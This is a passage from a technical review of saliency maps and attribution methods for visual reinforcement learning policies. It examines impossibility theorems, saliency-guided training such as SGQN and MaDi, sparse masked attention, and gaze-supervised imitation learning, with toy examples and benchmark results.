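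Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for exploration, not explanation. This advice is sound because in each case several accounts of the agent fit the same map. Their stronger claim, that maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour, needs qualification because the experiments don't show that the maps misrepresented the network's sensitivity to pixels. Practice has changed slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of maps on these agents as mainly exploratory, with little systematic or quantitative analysis.

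### A theorem about guessing

Attribution methods that come with mathematical guarantees still need further tests. Two popular ones are the Shapley value, which machine learning practitioners usually compute with a method called SHAP, and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the guarantees do not help with the questions people usually ask.

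The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Now suppose someone wants to know how the model behaves when input $j$ moves a little from its current value, and has narrowed this down to two possibilities, for example "the output stays the same" and "the output rises". They see the attribution and choose. Call the probability of correctly detecting the rise the sensitivity, and the probability of correctly reporting no change the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. Then, for any way of choosing that uses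 only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A person who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, which matches this limit. Reading the attribution is therefore "no better than guessing" in the worst case, meaning that the attribution alone gives no assurance of being right, whatever rule one uses to read it. This does not imply that attributions are random or that conclusions drawn from them are wrong half the time.

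The proof works by finding two models that behave differently in exactly the way in question and still get the same score. A version with one input is easy to write down. Let the ball be at $b=0.5$, with a baseline of 0, and compare the policies

$$f_A(b)=b\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B(b)=\min(1.25\,b,\;0.5).$$

Both functions output 0.5 now and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give the ball a score of 0.5 in each. But the output of $f_A$ changes as the ball moves, while the output of $f_B$ is the same for every ball position between 0.4 and the top of the screen. Linearity extends this example to models with more inputs, because adding a separate function of the other inputs doesn't change the ball's score.

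Two conditions must hold. The baseline must put some weight outside the range in question, as a black image or a training set nearly always does. The class of possible models must also include functions that combine any behaviour of interest near the current input with piecewise linear behaviour farther away. ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods work for them.

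None of the three maps described above is complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient perfectly predicts the effects of sufficiently small changes, and at $b=0.5$ it distinguishes $f_A$ from $f_B$, with slopes of 1 and 0. But "sufficiently small" may be smaller than any change of practical interest. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether the output would rise or fall if one input moved, and whether it was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The networks were classifiers and the image inputs were single pixels, so the result is little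 evidence about scores for larger regions. It does suggest that one should not read much into an individual pixel of a gradient map.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task exactly and then query the model. If the question is whether moving an input by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, one tries values in that range and looks. Suppose the model is smooth, in the sense that its output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as its input. With $n$ tries, this test raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

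$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 tries.

For a visual policy, this is a reason to ask about a few meaningful variables. Searching through every way a paddle's pixels could change is infeasible, and most of those changes are of no interest. It is probably more useful to ask whether the aim changes when the paddle moves by 0.1, and for the toy policy two runs are enough to answer that. With real images, one needs a way to make such a change. Toybox provides this for Atari games, and the edited scenes of Liu and colleagues provide it for a robot.

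### Rankings when inputs move together

Users of attribution often want only a ranking, such as whether the policy relies more on the ball or on the paddle. In training the two have the same height, an extreme case of collinearity, which is the statistical term for inputs that are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of such inputs cannot have three desirable properties at once. It is faithful if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same when one trains the model again. And it is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, where it means that scores add up.)

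The theorem assumes only that training can produce one model that relies more on the ball and another that relies more on the paddle. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say the ball. A stable ranking must then keep the ball first for every trained model. But a faithful ranking must put the paddle first for the model that relies more on the paddle.

The training games do not determine the toy policy's weights, so one run might end with 0.2 for the ball and 0.8 for the paddle, and the next with those weights swapped. The claim that the agent relies mostly on the paddle would then be true only of the first policy, even though both came from the same code and the same games.

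Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions, which gives up completeness and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. Here the average would be 0.5 for each input. That summarizes what this kind of training tends to produce, but it describes neither policy, and someone about to deploy the first one needs to know about its 0.8 attribution. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a faithful and complete ranking exists for a single fixed policy. Nudging the ball and the paddle separately will find that ranking, but the test has to be repeated after every retraining.

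How often two correlated features swap ranks also depends on how similar their importance is. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and compared their rankings. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped in only 2%. With small neural networks, 87% of all pairs were unstable, against 37% for the tree-based models they mainly studied, and noise in the attribution method explained little of this instability. They tested only tabular data and text, not policies. However, they also argue that rankings for individual examples are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings, which is relevant to saliency maps because each map describes one image. Neighbouring pixels are highly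 collinear, so the fine detail of a map may well differ between two training runs that have learned the same thing.

In real images, the ball and the paddle also differ in appearance. The paddle in Pong covers more pixels than the ball, and a network may find it easier to detect. If so, repeated training runs would favour the paddle, and the ranking would be faithful, stable and complete even though the policy relied on the wrong object every time. Agreement between training runs is therefore no evidence that a policy relies on the right object. Changing the training games would help with both problems. If the opponent sometimes lags behind the ball, $b$ and $e$ differ, and among the policies $wb+(1-w)e$ only the one with $w=1$ still plays perfectly.

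## Training a policy to rely on its own salient pixels

Changing the training data to break a spurious cue requires knowing the cue in advance, and often nobody does. A gradient saliency map takes only one backward pass to compute, so researchers have tried using it during training. They use the network's own map to choose which pixels to hide, then penalise the network if its output changes.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, did this for ordinary classifiers. For each training example $X$ with label $y$, their procedure finds the $k$ input features with the smallest gradients and replaces them, which gives a second input $\tilde X$. In images, the replacements are random values from the feature's range. The network $f$ then minimises

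$$\mathcal L\big(f(X),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. The purpose was to get cleaner saliency maps at the same accuracy, and Ismail and colleagues did not aim at robustness to new conditions. The procedure is fairly expensive. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the memory needed doubled.

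### Saliency-guided Q-networks

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to make policies keep working when the background changes. Its method, SGQN, extends any reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a Q-function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The state is a stack of the three latest frames. The paper builds SGQN on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a Q-function, called the critic, and a policy, called the actor, that learns to choose actions with high Q-values. The actor and critic receive their features from a shared encoder $f$.

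SGQN first computes a saliency map of the critic's output using guided backpropagation, which credited the wrong object in the two-unit example. It turns the map into a mask $M_\rho$ that is 1 for the highest values and 0 elsewhere. With $\rho=0.95$ the mask keeps the top 5%, equivalent to about 350 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame, and with $\rho=0.98$ the top 2%. Multiplying the image by the mask turns everything else black.

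The consistency loss asks the critic to give the masked image the same value as the full one:

$$L_C=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(f(s),a)-Q(f(s\odot M_\rho),a)\big)^2\Big].$$

SGQN adds $L_C$, weighted by $\lambda$, to the critic's ordinary loss $L_Q$, which trains it to predict returns. Without $L_Q$, a critic could minimize $L_C$ by giving every image the same value.

A second loss trains the encoder. SGQN blends the observation with a random photograph, an augmentation called overlay, and a small decoder $M_\theta$ has to predict the mask of the original image from the features of the blended one:

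$$L_{SL}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(M_\theta(f(\tau(s)),a),\;M_\rho(Q,s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the overlay, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises the decoder at each pixel for assigning low probability to the correct label. The decoder can only succeed if the encoder's output still indicates where the important things are when a photograph of a street is overlaid on the scene.

The two losses are meant to reinforce each other, in what Bertoin and colleagues call a virtuous circle. The consistency loss concentrates the critic's gradient on fewer pixels, so the masks contain less noise and make better labels for the decoder. Predicting those labels pushes the encoder towards features that don't depend on the photograph, and a critic built on such features has a less noisy gradient.

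This circularity could also reinforce a mistake, because the network's weights, and therefore its maps, are random at the start. Bertoin and colleagues answer that a random mask samples the image at random, and neighbouring pixels carry such similar information that enough remains for the critic to learn. This explains how training can start, but not why it should lead the network to rely on the right pixels, since, as they note, many critics that rely on different pixels can fit the training returns equally well.

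### The 2022 results and the benchmark since then

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk and swinging up a pole on a cart, always in front of the same background. They then tested the agents without further training. The "video easy" test replaces the background with natural video, and "video hard" also removes the ground and the shadows. On video hard, SGQN averaged a return of 748 out of a possible 1,000. The next best method, SVEA, which trains the critic on both clean and overlaid images, averaged 468, and unmodified SAC averaged 125.

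The ablation adds the two losses to SAC separately. (On video hard, its averages differ from the main results by a point. On video easy, it gives SAC an average of 321, against 286 in the main results.)

| Agent | Training background | Video easy | Video hard | Video hard as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
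| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

On video hard, the consistency loss alone adds 236 points and mask prediction alone adds 249, but together they add 621, which is decent evidence that the losses help each other. There is some reason for caution about the size of the effect, because the first column shows that plain SAC had not properly learned several of the tasks even on the training background. Part of the improvement under new backgrounds is therefore just better learning.

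The scores also depend on the experimental setup. When Bertoin and colleagues repeated each action for four time steps in every task, instead of choosing the number per task, SGQN's video hard average fell to 688 and SVEA's to 437. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) reran several methods on video easy with a partly different set of six tasks, and SGQN averaged 778, below SVEA's 845.

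SGQN no longer holds the record. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, reached a video hard average of 853 with SCPL, a direct successor that also applies the consistency loss to augmented images. But progress has been uneven. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, claim the state of the art for a method that separates task-relevant features from the rest. It leads in 9 of their 15 comparisons, but on video hard, SGQN's 2022 scores are still better for walker walk (739 against 444) and ball in cup (782 against 616). Across the five video hard tasks in their table, which omits SCPL, SGQN averages 748 and the new method 703.

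Researchers have meanwhile moved on to broader tests. The "color hard" test also changes the colours of the agent's own body, and SGQN trails SVEA on four of five tasks in the results that Wang and colleagues list. A mask does not protect against this change because it keeps the agent's pixels. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended the benchmark to 12 test distributions, including geometric changes. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tested seven types of distraction and report a mean return of 777.6 for their method on six control tasks, against 752.0 for the next best. These returns are not comparable with the video hard averages, and none of the eight methods they compared against trains on saliency maps. VIGOR trains an agent to predict the same future features from clean and augmented images, without identifying important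 pixels. It still has difficulty with unseen camera rotations.

### Five premises

The benchmark scores show that SGQN worked on these tasks. Whether one should expect it to work elsewhere depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Policies fail under new visual conditions because they depend on irrelevant pixels.
2. A saliency map finds the pixels that the network depends on.
3. Most of those pixels are the right ones.
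4. The consistency loss weakens the dependence on the others.
5. The focus learned on training images carries over to new images.

Unlike the brake light in the driving example, which predicts the driver's next action, the fixed background on this benchmark predicts nothing, but training never penalises the network for responding to it. Suppose a version of the toy policy also sees the brightness of the background, $g$, which is 0.5 throughout training, and computes $b+c\,(g-0.5)$. It plays perfectly in training for every value of $c$, but when $g$ is 0.9 it misses the ball by $0.4c$. Video hard, however, removes the ground and shadows, and a shadow does show where the body is, so some of the loss there may come from removing a useful cue.

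Another remedy is to leave this dependence in place and train the rest of the network to tolerate it. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how new visuals change the encoder's output. They found that the output mainly shifts and spreads along the few directions in which it already varied most during training, so they added random noise along those directions while training the policy. This improved returns under new visuals in Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and in simulated robot tasks, without masks or changes to the pixels. Their account is compatible with the first premise, since the encoder's output can shift only if it depends on the background.

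SGQN can work even if its saliency map is inaccurate at the start. The consistency loss intervenes on the input by blacking out everything outside the mask at once, which also exposes groups of pixels that can substitute for one another. If the map has missed a pixel that matters, the critic's output changes, and training then reduces the network's dependence on that pixel. The map becomes more accurate because the network changes to fit it. However, this applies to the critic and not to the actor. A pixel that raises the value of every action equally is salient for the critic but does not affect which action is best.

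The loss always replaces the other pixels with black, which limits how far it weakens the policy's dependence on them. Take the policy $b+g\,(g-0.5)$. It outputs $b$ at the training brightness of 0.5 and also at 0, so blacking out the background changes nothing and the loss is zero. At a brightness of 0.9, the policy misses the ball by 0.36. With the random replacement values of Ismail and colleagues, the loss would penalize this dependence. In SGQN, the overlay at least exposes the encoder to other backgrounds, which may be one reason the two losses do much better together than apart.

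### Whether the salient pixels are the right ones

The toy policy $0.2b+0.8e$ shows what happens when most of the dependence is on the wrong thing. Write its weights as $w_b$ and $w_e$ and apply the method to the policy's aim directly. In training $e=b$, so the loss for playing badly is $(w_b+w_e-1)^2\,\mathbb E[b^2]$. Suppose the mask has room for one object. It keeps the one with the steeper slope, the paddle. Blacking out the ball sets $b$ to 0 and changes the output by $w_b b$, so

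$$L_C=w_b^2\,\mathbb E[b^2].$$

Both losses are zero only when $w_b=0$ and $w_e=1$, so the method turns a policy that mostly follows the paddle into one that follows only the paddle. In the match with $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, the original policy aims at 0.42 and the retrained one at 0.3, which is further from the ball. The method amplifies whatever the network already relies on most. If training had instead started from $0.6b+0.4e$, the mask would have kept the ball and training would have produced a perfect player.

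A real mask would probably be large enough to include both objects, since the ball and the paddle together cover much less than 5% of a Pong screen. In that case, the consistency loss doesn't favor either object and leaves the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. The mask would easily include the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues too.

The tasks on which SGQN did so well barely test this premise, because each has one body or mechanism in front of a fixed background and nearly everything that moves is relevant. Evidence from more complicated scenes is mixed. In Bertoin and colleagues' own simulated robot tasks, reaching for a disc and putting a peg in a box, SGQN beat SVEA on average under new colours and textures, although in one version of the peg task it scored −72.0 to SVEA's −21.3. Sun and colleagues added a pushing task and found that SGQN did better than SVEA in the training scene (77.4 against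 65.7) but worse under both easy changes (36.7 against 48.5) and hard ones (42.0 against 46.7).

Choosing $\rho$ also involves some human judgement about which pixels are right. Bertoin and colleagues chose it by looking at masks for different values, and they concede that attribution maps reflect an anthropomorphic view of what a visual policy should be. On video hard, keeping 5% of the pixels instead of 2% lowered the cart and pole return from 569 to 457. They also acknowledge that SGQN might do poorly on tasks that require every pixel, but they think such tasks are unrealistic.

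### What the overlay contributes

A saliency map shows what the network uses, so the network has to learn what is irrelevant from something else. On this benchmark, a likely source is the overlay, which changes the background at random while the training target stays the same. The network therefore learns to ignore things that look like photographs.

The clearest evidence comes from MaDi, a method by Grooten and colleagues that uses no saliency maps. A small network, the Masker, computes a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel in a frame and multiplies the pixel by it before the actor and critic receive the frame. The Masker is trained only on the critic's loss. Keeping relevant pixels visible helps lower that loss, because the critic needs them to predict the return. Without augmentation, the background is always the same, so hiding it does little to lower the loss. With the overlay, a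 background pixel takes a new value each time the same state comes up in training, so hiding it makes the return easier to predict.

The table lists video hard averages for MaDi and SGQN. The first two rows cover six tasks and the last two cover five, so the averages are comparable only within each pair.

| Training | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| No input mask | 175 (SAC) | 481 (SVEA) |
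| Learned input mask | 183 | 664 (MaDi) |
| No consistency loss | 126 (SAC) | 375 (mask prediction only) |
| Consistency loss | 362 | 747 (SGQN) |

Without the overlay, the learned mask is nearly useless, but the consistency loss on its own delivers 38% of SGQN's total gain over SAC. This is presumably because a critic that uses few pixels has fewer ways to go wrong when the background changes. So saliency contributes something that augmentation does not, at least when the network already relies mostly on the moving body.

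The ablation doesn't show how the remaining gain divides between the overlay and the mask prediction, because SGQN always uses them together. A comparison with SODA, an earlier method, suggests that the mask is not an especially good prediction target. SODA trains the encoder to give an overlaid image the same features as a clean one, and it averaged 430 on video hard, against 375 for SAC with mask prediction. But saliency still helps when the overlay is already in use. Sun and colleagues trained a critic on clean and overlaid images, as SVEA does, with a consistency loss on both, and got 733, compared with the 467 they list for SVEA.

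The overlay contains a good deal of human knowledge, because whoever chooses it has decided that blending in a photograph should leave the right action unchanged. This makes it a null edit in the sense of Liu and colleagues. Researchers also tend to choose an augmentation that resembles the test conditions. For the robot tasks, Bertoin and colleagues replaced the overlay with random convolutions, which scramble colours and textures, because these better matched the test scenes. Sun and colleagues report SCPL results with random convolutions on color hard and with the overlay on the video tests. The match may matter less for other methods. Park and colleagues tried three different augmentations on three tasks and found strong generalisation with each, though the overlay did better than random convolutions.

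The overlay would not help the toy policy, because laying a photograph over a Pong screen dims both the ball and the paddle and leaves them at the same height in every training image.

### Whether the focus carries over to new images

SGQN uses its mask only in training. When the agent is in use, the network receives the whole image and is meant to ignore backgrounds it has never seen. Sun and colleagues report that it does so only partly. They mapped the regions that each agent's critic attends to on video hard, compared them with the task-relevant regions, and scored the match by F1, which is high only if the map marks most of the relevant pixels and few others. SGQN scored 0.463, SVEA 0.462 and SCPL 0.566. SGQN was slightly ahead of SVEA on area under the ROC curve, at 0.862 against 0.833. Its returns on the same test were 280 points higher than SVEA's, so better focus on new images seems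 unlikely to account for most of its lead, unless these maps are a poor measure of what the critics depend on.

MaDi still applies its mask after training, so the Masker has to work on unfamiliar images too. Grooten and colleagues tested MaDi on a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a red dot on a screen. When videos played behind the dot, MaDi's reward per step near the end of an episode fell from 1.95 to 0.74, and SVEA's fell from 1.18 to 0.47. MaDi earned more reward in both conditions, but it kept 38% of its reward and SVEA kept 40%, so the mask did not make it less sensitive to the videos.

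Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, argue that this is a general weakness of learned masks. A policy with an input mask computes $\pi(M(s)\odot s)$, where $M$ is itself a neural network that takes the entire image as input. $M$ may pick out the wrong pixels in an image unlike those in training, so the mask has the same problem it was supposed to solve. They count SGQN among the methods that mask the input. That is not quite right, but a version of the objection still applies, because SGQN's critic also learned what to ignore from training images alone.

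Their alternative puts the masks inside an attention network. A convolutional network first turns the image into a list of tokens, each describing one area and its position. Each attention layer then updates every token with information from the others. Horsch and colleagues add a switch to each link between tokens. For the link from token $j$ to token $i$, the network computes the probability of being open from those two tokens alone, then uses that probability to draw the switch at random, as 1 for open or 0 for closed. In the first layer, a new enemy in a far corner therefore can't affect whether two other tokens are linked. In later layers it can, but only through links that earlier layers left open.

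A loss keeps most of the links closed. Closing a link in one layer achieves little if the information gets through by another route, so the loss counts entire paths from the input to the output. If $M^l$ is the matrix of switches in layer $l$, the product

$$A=(M^{L}+I)\cdots(M^{2}+I)(M^{1}+I)$$

gives the number of open paths between each pair of tokens. The identity matrix $I$ is there because each token also carries its own content forward. A last set of switches determines which tokens the output reads. Let $|A^{\text{out}}|$ be the total number of open paths that reach the output and $\mu$ the largest number possible. The loss is

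$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\alpha-\frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big],$$

with a target share $\alpha$ of 0.05 in the main experiments.

Suppose there are only two tokens, one for the ball and one for the paddle, and two layers. With every switch open, 18 paths reach the output. If the output reads only the ball's token, and that token receives nothing from the paddle's, 4 paths remain, all from the ball. Cutting off the ball instead also leaves 4, all from the paddle. The loss controls how many paths stay open but not which ones, so it would not correct the toy policy either, and the correction has to come from the reward.

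In Procgen, the reward is more likely to discourage reliance on irrelevant cues, because the levels of each game differ in layout and appearance, and a cue that works in one level may fail in the next. Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten games and tested them on unseen levels. The table gives average returns for six of the games, first on training levels and then on unseen levels. The third agent uses a Masker like MaDi's.

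| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Attention with input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 9.73 → 2.35 | 14.42 → 11.32 | 15.75 → 11.96 | 26.51 → 21.61 |
| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| Fruitbot | 31.15 → 27.68 | 31.45 → 30.07 | 31.46 → 29.61 | 32.49 → 30.74 |
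| Coinrun | 9.78 → 8.92 | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |
| Leaper | 4.11 → 3.71 | 9.74 → 8.88 | 9.04 → 8.39 | 9.75 → 9.11 |

Sparse attention does far better than the alternatives in Dodgeball and Bigfish. In Dodgeball, where the agent mostly has to react to what is near it, every level of sparsity that Horsch and colleagues tried improved on plain attention. The improvement on unseen levels is small in Maze, where the right move depends on almost the whole picture. Fruitbot, Coinrun and Leaper show little or no improvement, and in Coinrun the plain convolutional network does slightly better. Input masks beat plain attention on unseen levels in only four of the ten games, which supports the complaint about them.

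The results are weaker evidence that sparse masks themselves generalise. Much of the gain appears on the training levels, where the sparse agent scores 13.24 in Dodgeball and plain attention 5.33, so sparsity evidently makes these games easier to learn. Compared with plain attention, sparse attention raises the share of the training return that the agent keeps on unseen levels from 72% to 83% in Dodgeball and from 79% to 82% in Bigfish, but lowers it from 84% to 55% in Maze. As evidence about the masks themselves, Horsch and colleagues show attention maps from example frames of Dodgeball and Maze, in which the sparse agent attends to similar areas in training and unseen levels. Hypotheses drawn from such maps would still need tests like the ones Atrey and colleagues ran on the enemies in Amidar.

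## Training a policy with relevance maps from people or other models

A network that relies mostly on the wrong thing needs correction from outside, because its own saliency map can't provide it. One source of correction is a relevance map, which marks the image regions that a policy should depend on. The map can come from people's eye movements, objects that a demonstrator points out, another model, or the moment when a robot touches something.

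Most of these methods use imitation learning, where the map can supply information that demonstrations lack. In the toy game, for example, a record of where the player looked might show that the ball is what matters.

### Matching the map or changing the actions

The more common approach compares the map with something inside the network. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, compare it with the features $\psi(o)$ that the last convolutional layer computes from the image. They average the absolute activations over the channels at each location, apply a softmax, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. If $A(o)$ is this activation map, $g$ the relevance map and $M$ the number of pixels, the loss is

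$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{BC}+\frac{\lambda}{M}\,\big\|A(o)-g\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_{BC}$ is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. In a transformer, the usual target is attention instead. The map becomes a distribution $G$ over image patches, and the extra term is $\lambda D_{KL}(G\,\|\,S)$, where $S$ is the share of attention that each patch receives. This term is large when the model pays little attention to a patch that the map marks strongly.

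The alternative is to intervene on the image and look at the output. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, make two altered copies of each image. In $o_{\text{gaze}}$ they blur the regions that the driver looked at, and in $o_{\text{rest}}$ they blur everything else. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal L_T=\max\Big(\|\pi(o)-\pi(o_{\text{rest}})\|^2-\|\pi(o)-\pi(o_{\text{gaze}})\|^2+\alpha,\;0\Big).$$

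It is zero once blurring the marked regions changes the output more than blurring the rest does, by a margin of at least $\alpha$.

Only this second loss acts directly on causal dependence, because a network can match a map without changing what its actions depend on. Suppose the toy policy stores $e$ at the paddle's location and a later layer multiplies it by 0.8. It could instead store $0.01e$ there and multiply it by 80. The activation at the paddle would then nearly vanish and the activation map would look right, but the policy's actions wouldn't change. Late features in a deep network also draw on a large part of the image, so a feature at the ball's location can encode the paddle's height. Attention maps have the same weakness, because the patches have already exchanged information by the last layer. Moreover, the usual penalty applies to attention from the instruction to the image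 patches, but in the VLA $\pi_0$ the action tokens attend to the patches directly.

Matching can still reduce a policy's dependence on the paddle in practice, because it may be easier to learn to ignore the paddle than to keep using it without the attention map showing it. But a policy can reach a low loss either way, so close agreement between its attention and a relevance map is weak evidence about what drives its actions.

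The blur loss is harder to satisfy by rescaling. Suppose that blurring an object makes the toy policy $w_bb+w_ee$ use the average height of 0.5 for it, that the ball is the marked object, and that $b=e=0.9$. If the weights sum to one, then

$$\mathcal L_T=\max\big(0.16\,(w_e^2-w_b^2)+\alpha,\,0\big)=\max\big(0.16\,(1-2w_b)+\alpha,\,0\big).$$

The loss falls as $w_b$ rises, although all of these policies play equally well in training. However, it only requires one effect to exceed the other. With $\alpha=0.05$, the loss reaches zero at $w_b\approx0.66$. In the match with $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, the policy with this weight aims at 0.69. This is much better than 0.42, but the policy still misses the ball by 0.21.

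### Human gaze

People tend to look at what they are about to act on, and an eye tracker can record this while they give a demonstration. Biswas and colleagues collected about 70 minutes of usable data from seven people driving in a virtual-reality version of the CARLA driving simulator. They then fine-tuned an existing driving policy. Blur maps had shown that this policy, when stopped at a red light, depended mostly on irrelevant regions such as the base of the traffic light. On a benchmark scored out of 100, the original policy got 7.01. Fine-tuning on the new driving data alone raised this to 7.81, and adding a loss based on gaze raised it to 9.61. Comparing the last two scores separates the effect of gaze from that of more data, but all three policies drive badly and the scores have no error bars.

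Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL on a much larger scale, recording 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They turned each gaze point into a soft spot on the map, with fainter spots for gaze shortly before and after. They trained eight models per game and method and ran each with 100 random seeds. In a "confounded" version of each game, an icon on the screen shows the previous action, much as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. GABRIL scored on average 13.0% higher than plain cloning in the normal games and 27.1% higher in the confounded ones. (The abstract's 179% compares GABRIL's improvement with those of other methods, so it is not an increase in score.) In CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 percentage points on routes seen in training and 8.5 on unseen ones.

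GABRIL still depends on the icon, since its scores drop when the icon is present. Averaged over the 15 games, it keeps 78% of its normal score with the icon, compared with 70% for plain cloning. In Demon Attack, its score falls from 1,122.7 to 436.7. Much of GABRIL's lead over plain cloning therefore comes from better play in general, and most of the damage from this confounder remains.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to confounders if the expert's gaze does not respond to the confounders and the network's features can be recovered exactly from the gaze map. They concede that the first assumption does not always hold, since experts get distracted too. The second would be undesirable, because the features would encode little beyond where the expert looked, and the policy couldn't distinguish a ball from a missile in the same place. The theorem therefore motivates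 the loss but doesn't cover the policies they trained.

They also tested the blur loss of Biswas and colleagues, which did worse than its closer link to causal dependence would suggest. It beat cloning by only 1.3% in the normal Atari games and 0.6% in the confounded ones, although it was the next best method in CARLA. This may be because a blurred icon on a small Atari screen still shows which action it stands for, so blurring it would hardly change the output and the loss would not detect the dependence.

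Robot datasets for training VLAs rarely include gaze, so Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used a network that predicts human gaze from video and trained $\pi_0$ with the attention loss. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Success on three real-robot tasks rose from 32% to 44%, 64% to 72% and 30% to 40%. The loss did change the attention, with the ten most-attended patches containing 19% of the predicted gaze before and 51% after.

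Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded real gaze instead. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by operating a robot through its camera feed, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. The operator saw one camera's view at a time, so a geometric procedure transferred each gaze point to the other cameras' views. Pani and colleagues then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with and without the attention loss and tested both versions on 18 real tasks, with 100 trials of each version per task. Average success was 48.1% without the loss and 58.6% with it, and every task improved, by 3 to 25 points.

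This is the best-measured robot result for relevance maps. With 1,800 trials per version, chance in the trials is very unlikely to explain the difference, though the trials don't measure how much success varies when the same model is trained again. It is less clear whether gaze made the policy rely less on spurious cues. Half of the trials kept the usual set-up, and the other half moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby ones or added distractors. Gaze raised success by 11.0 points in the usual set-up and by 10.0 points in the altered one. Success in the altered set-up was 72% of success in the usual one without gaze and 75% with it, so the gaze-trained policy was better at the tasks but not much less sensitive to these changes.

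Success also depends heavily on the weight of the loss. On six of the tasks, the baseline succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for $\lambda=0.001$, 58.0% for $\lambda=0.01$ and 38.0% for $\lambda=10$. Pani and Yang found a similar pattern in simulation. The harm done by larger weights suggests that gaze doesn't mark exactly what a policy needs.

### Marks and spoken instructions

Gaze is a by-product of acting, but demonstrators can also deliberately indicate what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), demonstrators stick small printed markers on relevant objects before the demonstration and name objects aloud during it. The robot receives the markers' positions, and a segmentation model finds the named objects in the images. Software later paints over the markers so that the policy cannot rely on seeing them.

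Training has two phases. In the first, the method blacks out everything except the indicated objects, giving a masked image $y'$. An encoder $f$ turns this image into features, some of which must reproduce the marker positions, and a policy learns to imitate the demonstrator from those features. In the second phase, a new encoder $c$ receives the full image $y$ and learns to produce the same features:

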